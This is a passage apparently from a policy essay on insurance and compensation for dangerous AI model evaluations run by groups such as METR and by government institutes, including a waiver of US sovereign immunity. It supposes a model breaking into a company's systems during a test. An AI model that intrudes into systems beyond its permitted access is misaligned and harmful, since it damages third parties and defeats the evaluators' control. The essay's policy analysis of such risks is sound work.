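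This arrangement would also protect small evaluators and nonprofits such as METR, which might otherwise have to give up dangerous tests. The developer could pay the premium as part of each test's cost, since it needs the test and usually has far more money. Government institutes should compensate outsiders on the same terms. In the United States, that would require a clear waiver of the government's legal immunity. Without one, a company could get compensation if a model broke into its systems during a private evaluator's test, but not if the same thing happened during a federal test.
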